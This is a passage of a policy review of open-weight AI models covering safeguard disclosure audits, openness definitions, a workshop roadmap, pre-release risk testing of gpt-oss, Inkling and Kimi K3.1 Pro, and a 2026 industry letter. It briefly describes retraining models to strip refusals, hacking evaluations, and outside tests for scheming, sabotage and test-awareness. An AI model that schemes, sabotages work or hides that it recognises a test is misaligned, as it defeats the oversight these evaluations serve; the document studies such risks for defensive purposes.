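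This could be valuable for closed models, but it adds little for open ones, because anyone with the weights can run the test directly. Outsiders can't tell from published weights which data a model was trained on, and the faster method doesn't prove anything about that. Casper and colleagues add that many safety procedures involve judgments that are hard to state precisely enough for a proof, and that no system yet exists for issuing and checking such certificates. They expect proof of training, like encryption, to have only niche uses for safety.

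### What developers disclosed in 2025

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models to find out which of their five kinds of safeguard developers report using. From the organisations that had released general-purpose models in 2025, they took the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of October 15 that year and chose each one's most downloaded model. They added image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, five according to the paper's text but six in its table.

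They recorded how much information the documents gave about using each safeguard for safety. Data filtering was the only safeguard that several developers mentioned.

| What the documents say about safety-related data filtering | Language models | Image and video models |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 | None |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Phi-4 | None |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | FLUX, Wan2.x |
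| Nothing | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo, LTX-Video |

The documents for six of the ten language models mentioned data filtering at least briefly. Some of those passages concern data for later safety training rather than pretraining data, whose filtering seems to matter most for tamper resistance. OpenAI reported tampering tests for gpt-oss in a separate paper. None of the sixteen models' documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance.

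Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. For example, Stability AI offered a hosted version of Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the audited document is a 2021 research paper that predates the release. The audit also leaves out the separate content filters that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published to accompany their models. It doesn't assess quality either, so a long passage about a barely effective filter counts for more than a sentence about a good one. The audit is best read as a measure of what outsiders could learn from the documents.

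Developers show some signs of disclosing more in 2026. Moonshot announced that it had filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Z.ai, whose documents for GLM-4.5 covered none of the five safeguards, has since explained how it staged the release of GLM-5.3. But these are two prominent models from companies under close scrutiny, so they aren't enough to establish that the typical report has improved. Establishing that would require repeating the count for the most downloaded models of 2026.

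### Why companies have little reason to do this research

Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why developers don't report using these safeguards: they don't use them, they use them without saying so, or the safeguards don't yet work well enough. They also think private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. Enough tampering can defeat any such safeguard, so a research team may invest heavily in one that only slows attackers down. Casper and colleagues call the science behind these safeguards a "collective good" that needs collective effort.

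Outside researchers could do more of the work, but some large developers make that harder. Casper and colleagues report that these companies don't consistently offer researchers a safe harbor, and that some hinder good-faith safety testing with legal terms or technical obstacles.

The argument about incentives is plausible, but the paper supports it with reasoning, not evidence about budgets or decisions inside companies. The audit can't confirm it either, since weak incentives and immature methods would both lead to the same omissions in the documents. The distinction matters to funders because more research grants could help if the methods are the obstacle, but if companies have no reason to adopt a method that works, somebody will also have to pay them to use it, require it or make it cheap enough for them to adopt willingly. Casper and colleagues do suggest one motive that companies might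 share: better safeguards could prevent a backlash that would deprive everyone of the benefits of open-weight models.

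## A workshop across sectors and four disagreements about openness

Casper and colleagues started from the ways people could misuse an open-weight model, whereas the organisers of an American workshop asked participants what future they wanted and how open AI could help bring it about. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Their research agenda is mostly about public computing, funding, participation and usefulness, with very little about weapons or cyberattacks.

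### Who took part and what they did

The US National Science Foundation funded the workshop, with additional support from Mozilla. The organisers had 88 people on their invitation list and received nominations for 12 more. Of these, 75 registered. About 55% of them (41 people) worked in academia, 20% in civil society or nonprofit organisations, 15% (11 people) in industry and 9% in government.

The first day had talks and panels. On the second day, participants worked in the same mixed groups of seven to nine for three sessions. They first imagined the world they would like to live in ten years later and worked backward to the kinds of openness and governance that could lead to it. Next they turned these visions into actions. In the last session they listed open questions, gaps in knowledge and the methods researchers would need.

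The organisers chose not to seek consensus, because pressure to agree can keep people from voicing minority views and conflicting interests. The Bellagio group, by contrast, had published a list of points on which its members were coming to agree. Smith and colleagues had still expected the groups' visions to converge, and they broadly did on aims such as economic justice, democratic control of AI and people's control over their own data. But the groups diverged when they discussed how openness should work in practice.

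### The research roadmap

The roadmap has eight subjects, which the workshop did not rank. Each has proposed actions and research topics. For each subject, the table lists one action and one research topic, phrased as a question.

| Subject | A question to research | A proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and degrees of openness | How do communities, companies and governments differ in what they value about openness? | Compel companies by law to open their models, at least to researchers |
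| Evaluation and standards | Which tests would capture a model's effects on society as well as its technical performance? | Add environmental criteria to funding and procurement |
| Responsibility, safety and usefulness | Which properties, such as privacy, can anyone realistically guarantee in an open model? | Favour smaller models over endless scaling |
| Governance and institutions | How do governments, companies and large open projects decide what to open? | Give communities real decision-making power |
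| Inclusive design, capacity and communities | How do working conditions and recognition affect who contributes? | Invest in AI literacy and community-led models |
| Infrastructure and resources | How far can quantization and distillation reduce the computing that models need? | Build public computing facilities and a "public option" for AI |
| Funding, economics and incentives | Which ways of funding open AI stay viable over time? | Pay contributors |
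| Applications and public good | In which fields do open models do better than closed ones? | Support open models for healthcare, climate research and public services |

The roadmap covers safety and usefulness together in one of its eight subjects. It calls for safeguards against harmful use and for ways of reducing risk that are specific to open models, a phrase broad enough to cover nearly all of Casper and colleagues' sixteen problems. But it doesn't mention biological weapons, hacking or tampering. Smith and colleagues cite the technical agenda for the point that closed models also enable large-scale misuse, although most of that agenda is about risks that are harder to manage when weights are public.

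The opening exercise probably explains much of the difference. People who picture a good future and work backwards will notice a lack of computers, money and training, while people who picture an attacker will think of tamper resistance. The invitations also mattered, because the organisers looked for expertise in open source software, open AI, and AI's effects on equity, human rights, justice or sustainability, but don't mention looking for specialists in biological or cyber risk. Some groups also kept discussions less technical so that everyone could take part, which may be why few of the topics are specific enough to turn directly into an experiment.

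The roadmap's priorities still address a real problem. A university that can't afford the hardware for Kimi K3.1 Pro gains little from permission to download it. The Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, had already called access to public computing a "major bottleneck" for researchers and grassroots groups, and it also wanted open evaluation tools and new kinds of funding. Since both lists come from people who want open AI to succeed, their agreement is weak evidence of how important these needs are compared with preventing misuse.

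At least one proposal conflicts with the technical findings. Participants wanted ways to withdraw a model or make it unlearn data, partly to protect people's rights over their data. A company can do this with a model on its own servers, but not with weights that people have already downloaded.

### Proposals that pull in different directions

Smith and colleagues describe four tensions that participants seldom argued about openly. The researchers found these tensions mostly by looking for proposals that could not easily coexist.

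Some participants treated openness as a goal in itself, while others valued it as a means to ends such as equity or a wider distribution of power. One group included "open = inclusive" and "open = unbiased" among its proposals. Another proposal was to hold open models to no higher ethical standards than closed ones, because extra burdens could discourage contributors. The clearest disagreement was over the law, where one proposal was "Safe harbor for open developers" and another was "Liability regime that holds developers accountable for foreseeable harms".

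Smith and colleagues associate the safe harbor with openness as an end and liability with openness as a means. The connection is loose, because someone who cares only about cheaper medical research might also want a safe harbor so that developers keep publishing useful models. A law could combine the two by protecting developers who had run agreed tests and holding the others liable. The hard part would be deciding which misuse is "foreseeable", since every developer knows that strangers can remove a model's refusals. If that makes all later misuse foreseeable, few companies will risk publishing weights. But if a stranger's changes release the developer from responsibility, the liability rule will rarely apply to the worst cases. The roadmap includes a comparison of legal frameworks but not this question.

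Participants also differed over whether to release more or to make existing releases easier to use. Some saw openness mainly as a matter of producing more models and datasets. Others thought people also need education, support, and models that run on local machines, work in their languages and suit users with disabilities. Funders can pay for both, but money spent on training another model can't also be spent on teaching people to use existing ones. Several participants preferred small models built for a particular purpose. Özcan and colleagues, who started from safety, also favour helping people use existing models, so people who disagree about catastrophic risk could support some of the same spending.

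The most direct contradiction was over whether openness should be compulsory. One group offered both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities." The second statement could simply be an exception to the first. Another proposal has that form, making openness the norm for publicly funded systems, with narrow exceptions where it would endanger vulnerable groups.

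Data is harder to handle by making exceptions to openness. Some participants wanted more open data from outside rich countries so that models would work for more people. Others feared that outsiders would take the data and give nothing back, or thought that some cultural knowledge should not be public at all. The Bellagio group would also restrict certain models, based on what they can do. Conditions based on data and on capabilities can give opposite answers about whether to release a model. A model trained entirely on willingly shared data might be dangerous, and a harmless one might contain a community's stories taken without consent.

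The last disagreement is about whether openness is enough to spread power. Some participants expected collective governance to grow out of a shared pool of models and data. Others thought the result would depend on who builds, governs and uses them. Some evidence favours the second group. Smith and colleagues note that the most fully open models, which come mainly from universities and nonprofits, usually get less attention and use than large companies' models. This may be because the fully open models are weaker, but that would also suggest that openness without resources brings little influence.

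Smith and colleagues concede that the opposing views on access and on sufficiency are compatible in principle. Only the disputes over liability and compulsion would therefore require a legislator to choose a side, or at least write careful exceptions.

### Defining open source AI

According to Smith and colleagues, whoever defines "open" also helps set the research agenda. They draw on *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025), which calls for supplementing the existing definition of open source AI with other aspects of openness. On this view, definitions influence regulation, liability and institutional incentives. If "open" means only that the weights are public, then training data, computing and decision-making can look like side issues, and fewer people will fund research on them.

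Smith and colleagues add two related kinds of power. Companies decide what to release and own much of the infrastructure, including model-building software whose default settings affect what other people build. Developers put their own values into models, as users discovered when DeepSeek's models would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Companies also benefit from the lack of a settled definition of openness. People have serious arguments for almost every degree of openness, so a company can defend whichever degree serves its business.

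The history of the main definition only partly fits this account, because a nonprofit wrote it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which also maintains the standard definition of open source software, consulted over 100 people from 27 countries, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Its board approved the definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights and code, but lets them give detailed information about the training data instead of the data itself. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, OSI argues that privacy, copyright and other laws make large datasets very hard to share across borders, so a stricter rule would put open source AI at a disadvantage against closed systems.

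Critics objected to the definition at once. FOSS Force (2025), a news site about open source software, lists their main complaints: it does not require open training data, the term "open source" may not suit AI, and stretching the term could make it useless. Mitchell (2024), in *OSI AI*, accused OSI of trying to establish new authority over the industry and considered consensus already lost. Without the training data, nobody can independently reproduce a model, but requiring developers to release all of it would exclude those who cannot legally share theirs.

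In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries adopted a non-binding, four-tier vocabulary for AI openness. The G7 (2026) reserves the top tier for systems released with all their training data. "Open Source AI" allows developers to withhold some data, but only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. "Open Weights AI" comes with weights and the code to run them under an unrestricted licence, while "Weights Available AI" is similar but has a licence that limits use. The Open Source Initiative (2026) reports that its staff spent three months helping to draft and negotiate the text. The adopted text is stricter on training data than OSI's own definition.

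Even careful definitions of openness can rank the same models differently. The glossary in Smith and colleagues' paper classes Meta's Llama 2 as an open-weight model and puts OpenAI's gpt-oss one level lower, as partially open. The G7's tiers would reverse that order, because gpt-oss has a standard open source licence and Meta restricts what people can do with Llama.

### Does the definition set the research agenda?

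OSI's definition has not so far changed what companies release, which counts against the power that Smith and colleagues ascribe to definitions. RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, describes adoption of the definition as minimal in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*. The firm sorted 40 prominent non-closed models into the G7's tiers. Half were "Open Weights", half were "Weights Available", and none reached either of the open source tiers. RedMonk left out fully open models such as OLMo because it did not consider them competitive.

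RedMonk concludes that the G7 has in effect made "open weights" the industry's working term, while keeping a definition of open source AI that no major model meets. In that case, official language has followed the companies' practice, which supports Smith and colleagues' point about control over releases more than the one about control over terminology.

Companies can also influence the terms through licences. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence it had developed with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. It avoids the dispute over definitions by granting rights to whatever a developer chooses to publish, without setting requirements for what that should include. As TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) explains, users lose those rights if they join a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software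 company Red Hat, expects some people to object to the copyright part, given the complaints that developers have trained models on open source code without permission. The clause could discourage people with such complaints from suing.

Openness most clearly affects research through what it lets scientists study. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added new facts to OLMo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot them. They could do this only because the full dataset and saved copies of the model from different points in training were public. A company that publishes only weights therefore rules out some research, whatever it calls the release.

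OSI itself links the definition to priorities. In October 2026 it scheduled discussions in Raleigh and Barcelona on the definition's future, and it invites participants to help set its priorities for research, policy and advocacy (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). But Casper and colleagues wrote a detailed agenda without first settling what "open source AI" means, because the problems it covers arise whenever weights are public. Disputes over the term matter more for research on reproducibility and access than for research on tampering.

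### Who set the workshop's agenda

The argument about agenda-setting also applies to the people who made it. A steering committee influenced who was invited, and one of its members helped lead the workshop and also led the analysis. Co-authors who had taken part in the workshop discussed the interpretation, but no outsiders did. One of the 23 authors works at OSI and another at Mozilla, organisations with long-standing positions on what "open" should mean. None of the 23 lists a leading AI developer as an employer.

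Most participants lived in the United States, and the others lived in Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. None lived in China, although it has a leading role in open-weight models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the American majority and possible selection bias, and say that the results don't generalise statistically.

Without a ranking, the roadmap is hard to use as evidence of priorities. The table of results would look the same whether a proposal for public computing came from every group or from one. The tensions are also hard to interpret, because two incompatible notes might come from opponents, from people who had not read each other's notes, or from one person listing options. The groups' output shows that both ideas were present, but not how many people held either or how firmly.

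Smith and colleagues suggest large surveys as a next step. The paired proposals would make good survey questions if respondents had to choose between them or divide a fixed budget among the eight subjects. Adding tamper resistance to the list of subjects would show whether the workshop's participants thought it unimportant or had no reason to bring it up.

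## What companies tested before release: gpt-oss, Inkling and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company about to publish a model's weights has limited time for tests and must choose what to look for. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Moonshot have each described how they chose, for gpt-oss in August 2025, Inkling in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. All three checked whether their model could help with serious attacks, but they differed on what would count as a reassuring result.

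### How dangerous could someone make gpt-oss?

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated the danger by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, instead retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, to test what an attacker could turn it into. They trained one version only to stop refusing requests and gave others extra training in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept all of these versions private. The team assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of a million dollars or more who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

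OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a study of whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. "High" is a level in OpenAI's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The rules also cover AI that improves itself, which the team left out of the study because gpt-oss was not close to that threshold.

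OpenAI's team ran four biology tests itself and four more with SecureBio, a nonprofit. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. For one new test, biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online, then introduced mistakes for the model to diagnose. The team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High.

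The version retrained for biology scored one point higher than o3 on one of the team's own four tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss without web access.

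Retraining barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Its scores on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with security and happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too soon. They compared gpt-oss only with o3 on these tests, so the study does not show whether it was better at hacking than other open-weight models.

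OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They describe the marginal risk as small but the measurements as noisy. The study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over the other open-weight models, because the team did not retrain those. But an attacker with more training material or better tools might get more out of gpt-oss than the team did.

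The study also found that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several sets of biology data in the model's pretraining by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A model trained on half of a subject's literature may still learn most of the subject, so this result is weak evidence about stricter filters that remove nearly all of the data.

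### What OpenAI asked its reviewers

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and published its account in October. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risks, would improve or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, nor did it consider better-funded actors, such as a biotechnology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result.

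METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight, plus one that OpenAI partly addressed. At least one recommendation led OpenAI to fix a test that asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures. The test had been overstating the models' performance, so OpenAI ran all of them again after fixing it.

That test mattered most because it was the only one of the four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A retrained gpt-oss that falls short of o3 is reassuring only if o3 was safely below the High threshold, and METR describes o3 as close to it.

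METR therefore asked how OpenAI decides that a model is High. OpenAI first replied that the process was holistic, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing the review. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

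### Inkling and the "most open option"

Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, released Inkling on July 15, 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company wanted a model that customers could adapt and was not trying to win on benchmarks. It published Inkling's weights immediately but held back those of a lighter model, Inkling-Small, for further testing. Both models were out by the end of the month. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained its reasoning for the releases.

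Under the policy, Thinking Machines asks "Is the model safe?" and "Is the ecosystem ready?" The ecosystem here means the defences in place once a model is public. For example, organisations can patch their software early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers can build AI tools that strengthen defences. Defenders need capable models to prepare, but every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines therefore suggests widening access in stages, such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer should "choose the most open option the evidence supports". A model that is too risky today may become acceptable later as defences improve.

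This is similar to the Centre for Future Generations' tiered-release proposal and has the same gap. Thinking Machines sets no standard for how much evidence it takes to "support" a release, and it makes the judgment itself.

The company's internal tests of Inkling covered what the model knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge. They also covered general misuse, including by AI agents, and harmful requests in 17 languages that used text, images or sound. Each harmful request was paired with a similar harmless one, so that a model could not do well just by refusing everything. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

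Four outside organisations also tested the model before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, including through conversations about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking risks. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage its work or recognise that it was being tested. The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become, much as OpenAI had done.

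Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. One weakness of this comparison is that the existing models may themselves be too dangerous. But the company did look beyond test scores, asking whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had acknowledged that such differences could matter but counted only scores. The question is worth asking because an attacker might prefer a convenient model to a slightly more capable one. It is also awkward for Thinking Machines, which made Inkling for customisation and offers a service, Tinker, for customising it.

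The question about the ecosystem influenced the decision much less. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines concentrated on whether it would add to existing risks. Until the company builds a model more capable than those already public, it will be unclear how it would judge whether the world is ready for one.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI worried about Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability and tried to reduce it before release. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with substantially more computing spent on the later stages of training. According to Maier's newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot reported that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this later training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general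 data and to security tasks among those the model practised on. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

The company then measured the effect with an in-house test, in which models try to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. Constantin reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
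| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3. The removal reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, since the released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model also scored near the top of the scale, where it is harder to distinguish between strong models.

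The test may have had only 21 tasks, since all four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), although a larger test could produce the same percentages. If there were only 21, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance.

Government tests confirm that the released model is strong, but they cannot show how much the removal weakened it. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published results for Kimi K3 in July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The technology news site TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

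In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, adds that each successful attack cost about $42 and that Kimi refused none of the tasks. AISI did not have to trick or modify the model, and an attacker might not have to either.

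### Can a developer filter out hacking?

There are at least two plausible reasons why so much of the ability survived. One is that Moonshot started from Kimi K3, and leaving security material out of later training would not erase what K3 had already learned. The filtering experiments with the best results removed the material from the start of training.

Hacking may also depend more on general skill than on specialist knowledge. The gpt-oss study supports this, since in 2025 extra hacking practice hardly helped a model that mismanaged its time and tools. If those were the real obstacles, training a model to program better and work more persistently will also make it better at hacking, even without any security material. Biology is different because many of the dangerous facts appear in a small share of documents. To weaken a model's hacking much further, a company would probably have to make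 it worse at programming, which is a large part of what its customers want.

Moonshot did not want to remove the model's hacking ability completely. According to Maier, the company argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. It said it aimed to keep open weights from extending what AI can do in hacking. It says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

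This is a reasonable position, but the in-house test measures only attacks. To measure what defenders lost, someone would have to test the released and unfiltered versions on finding and repairing flaws. If filtering reduced the model's repair ability as much as its attack ability, Moonshot merely made the model slightly worse at security. If the released version repairs flaws about as well as the unfiltered one, the company has made some progress on the question Casper and colleagues left open, whether filtering can separate attack from defense.

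The scores also describe the model before anyone has changed it. A capable group could train it on security material again, and the unfiltered version's 90.5% is a rough guide to the score they might reach. Retraining the released model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would show how much work that takes.

### What each company measured and left to others

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
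| Dangers covered | Biology and hacking | Weapons, hacking, general misuse, vulnerable users, loss of control | Hacking |
| Most dangerous version examined | Retrained for biology or hacking | Fine-tuned to bring out its worst abilities | Trained with the security material left in |
| Main comparison | Open-weight models and o3 | Open-weight models | Its own unfiltered version, and closed models |
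| Outsiders' part | METR reviewed the methods, and SecureBio helped run tests | Four organisations tested it before release | AISI tested it after release |
| Left to others | Safeguards that resist retraining, and society's defences | Much of the work of getting defences ready | Checking the company's figures |

Inkling's assessment is the broadest of the three and the only one that gives much attention to the everyday harms that concerned the Columbia Convening, such as a chatbot's replies to someone who is suicidal. OpenAI gave the fullest account of its methods and their limits. Moonshot published the most useful single comparison because it trained the same model with and without the data removal, whereas OpenAI had to judge its own data reduction by comparing two different models.

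The companies also used different baselines. OpenAI and Thinking Machines asked what their models would add to the open-weight models already available. Moonshot's stated limit is the best closed models, a looser standard. By Moonshot's figures, though, Kimi K3.1 Pro would also have passed the stricter comparison on this test, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher.

OpenAI was the most explicit about how long its test results would remain reassuring. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace. Developers would then need ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks, and society would need stronger defences against biological and computer attacks. Other agendas include both needs, but one company's pre-release tests can't meet either.

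### When a company judges its own release

The obvious criticism is that each company chose the tests, decided which results were acceptable and then benefited from the release. A company can pick a flattering comparison, or stop looking for dangerous abilities a little early, without intending to mislead anyone. METR's experience shows how much an outside reviewer may still be unable to see. Maier makes a similar complaint about Moonshot, whose key claim compares its model with closed ones on a test that outsiders cannot check.

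In the companies' defence, some of these tests are very hard for anyone else to do. OpenAI used its best training methods to make gpt-oss dangerous, and a reviewer with weaker methods would probably have underestimated the worst case. Only Moonshot could train the unfiltered version of its model. The companies also published some unfavourable results. OpenAI reported that reducing the biology data made no clear difference, and Moonshot reported that its model could still exploit four out of five flaws after the removal.

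Open weights also make it easier to check a developer's judgment, since anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests or devise harsher ones. But the results may come too late to inform the release. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out almost five weeks after the weights. The July assessment of Kimi K3, however, came out before Moonshot published that model's weights, so outside tests can inform a release if the developer provides access and waits for the results.

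METR suggests a smaller change that leaves the decision with the company. Developers would publish their risk thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. If new tests make that impractical, they could show the updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. A company could still set a lax threshold, but outsiders could see it and tell whether the company had changed it after seeing the scores.

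## The July 2026 industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Some US officials were considering whether American businesses should be allowed to use the strongest open-weight models. The dispute led to an industry letter in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later. The letter and the reply both oppose a ban on open-weight models, but they disagree about whether wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers.

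### From Kimi K3 to the letter

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects (*Kimi K3*) that it was clearly the strongest open model so far. On one widely used index, only models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher.

On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that US officials were again considering limits on Chinese models. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked several such attempts the year before. That week Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

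The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them, but OpenAI and Google signed within days. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 77 names by July 27, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by August 2. A later copy on Microsoft's website lists 273 and still does not include Anthropic.

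The letter's supporters got much of what they wanted, at least for a while. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting, the administration backed away from restrictions after the industry protested and turned to making American models more competitive.

### What the letter asks for

The signatories want the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers. They also want it to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The spending requests resemble those of the American workshop on openness, although most of the signatories are companies. The letter doesn't give an amount for any request or explain when a restriction would stop being premature.

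The letter's signatories argue that businesses can use cheap, specialised models for routine work and pay for the best models only when they need them. They add that open weights let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On safety, they argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The letter's signatories support the safety argument by comparing open weights with open source software, which many people can inspect and repair. A critique on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), objects that nobody can read billions of weights as a programmer reads code. The argument therefore depends on people being able to test a model, which is a weaker claim. The objection is mostly right, though access to the weights also lets researchers study a model's inner workings.

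### Anthropic's three measures

In his post on Anthropic's website, Amodei says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He also worries that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks, and that models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not address these fears, because China's army does not need a public download and attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

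Amodei proposes three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** American companies would not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and the government would act against smuggling. Amodei believes that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Governments would deter companies from training models on huge numbers of outputs taken from a competitor's model. Distillation needs much less computing than training from scratch, so it can partly make up for a shortage of chips.
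- **Mandatory testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Only the testing requirement is mainly about how to release a model. The other two measures would apply just as much if Chinese developers kept all their weights secret. Amodei does not say how capable a model must be before it needs testing, or which results should stop a release. He says testing must be global to be effective. If only the United States required it, the rule would bind Amazon but not necessarily Moonshot. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because doing so is in its own interest.

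Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replies that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes these models good. This is a fair criticism of the combined effect on Chinese developers, who would have fewer chips and less training data. It is less convincing when applied to the testing requirement, because an open-weight model could pass the tests. How many would pass depends on a standard that Amodei does not define.

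The letter and the post both accept that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and that nobody can withdraw weights after release. Both favor targeted rules against unlawful distillation. Both also call for better evaluation, but the letter asks the government to invest in evaluation tools without requiring anyone to use them, while Amodei wants to make testing compulsory. These proposals could be combined, since a testing requirement would work better with publicly funded tools that developers and outsiders can share.

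### Software, where defenders can repair the flaw

The letter states that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' so that they can detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Lambert argues that the best American models have guardrails that limit their use for security work. If the government also cut off Chinese open-weight models, attackers abroad could still use them to probe American systems, while defenders would have only the restricted American models. Hugging Face had a similar problem with closed models during the July intrusion.

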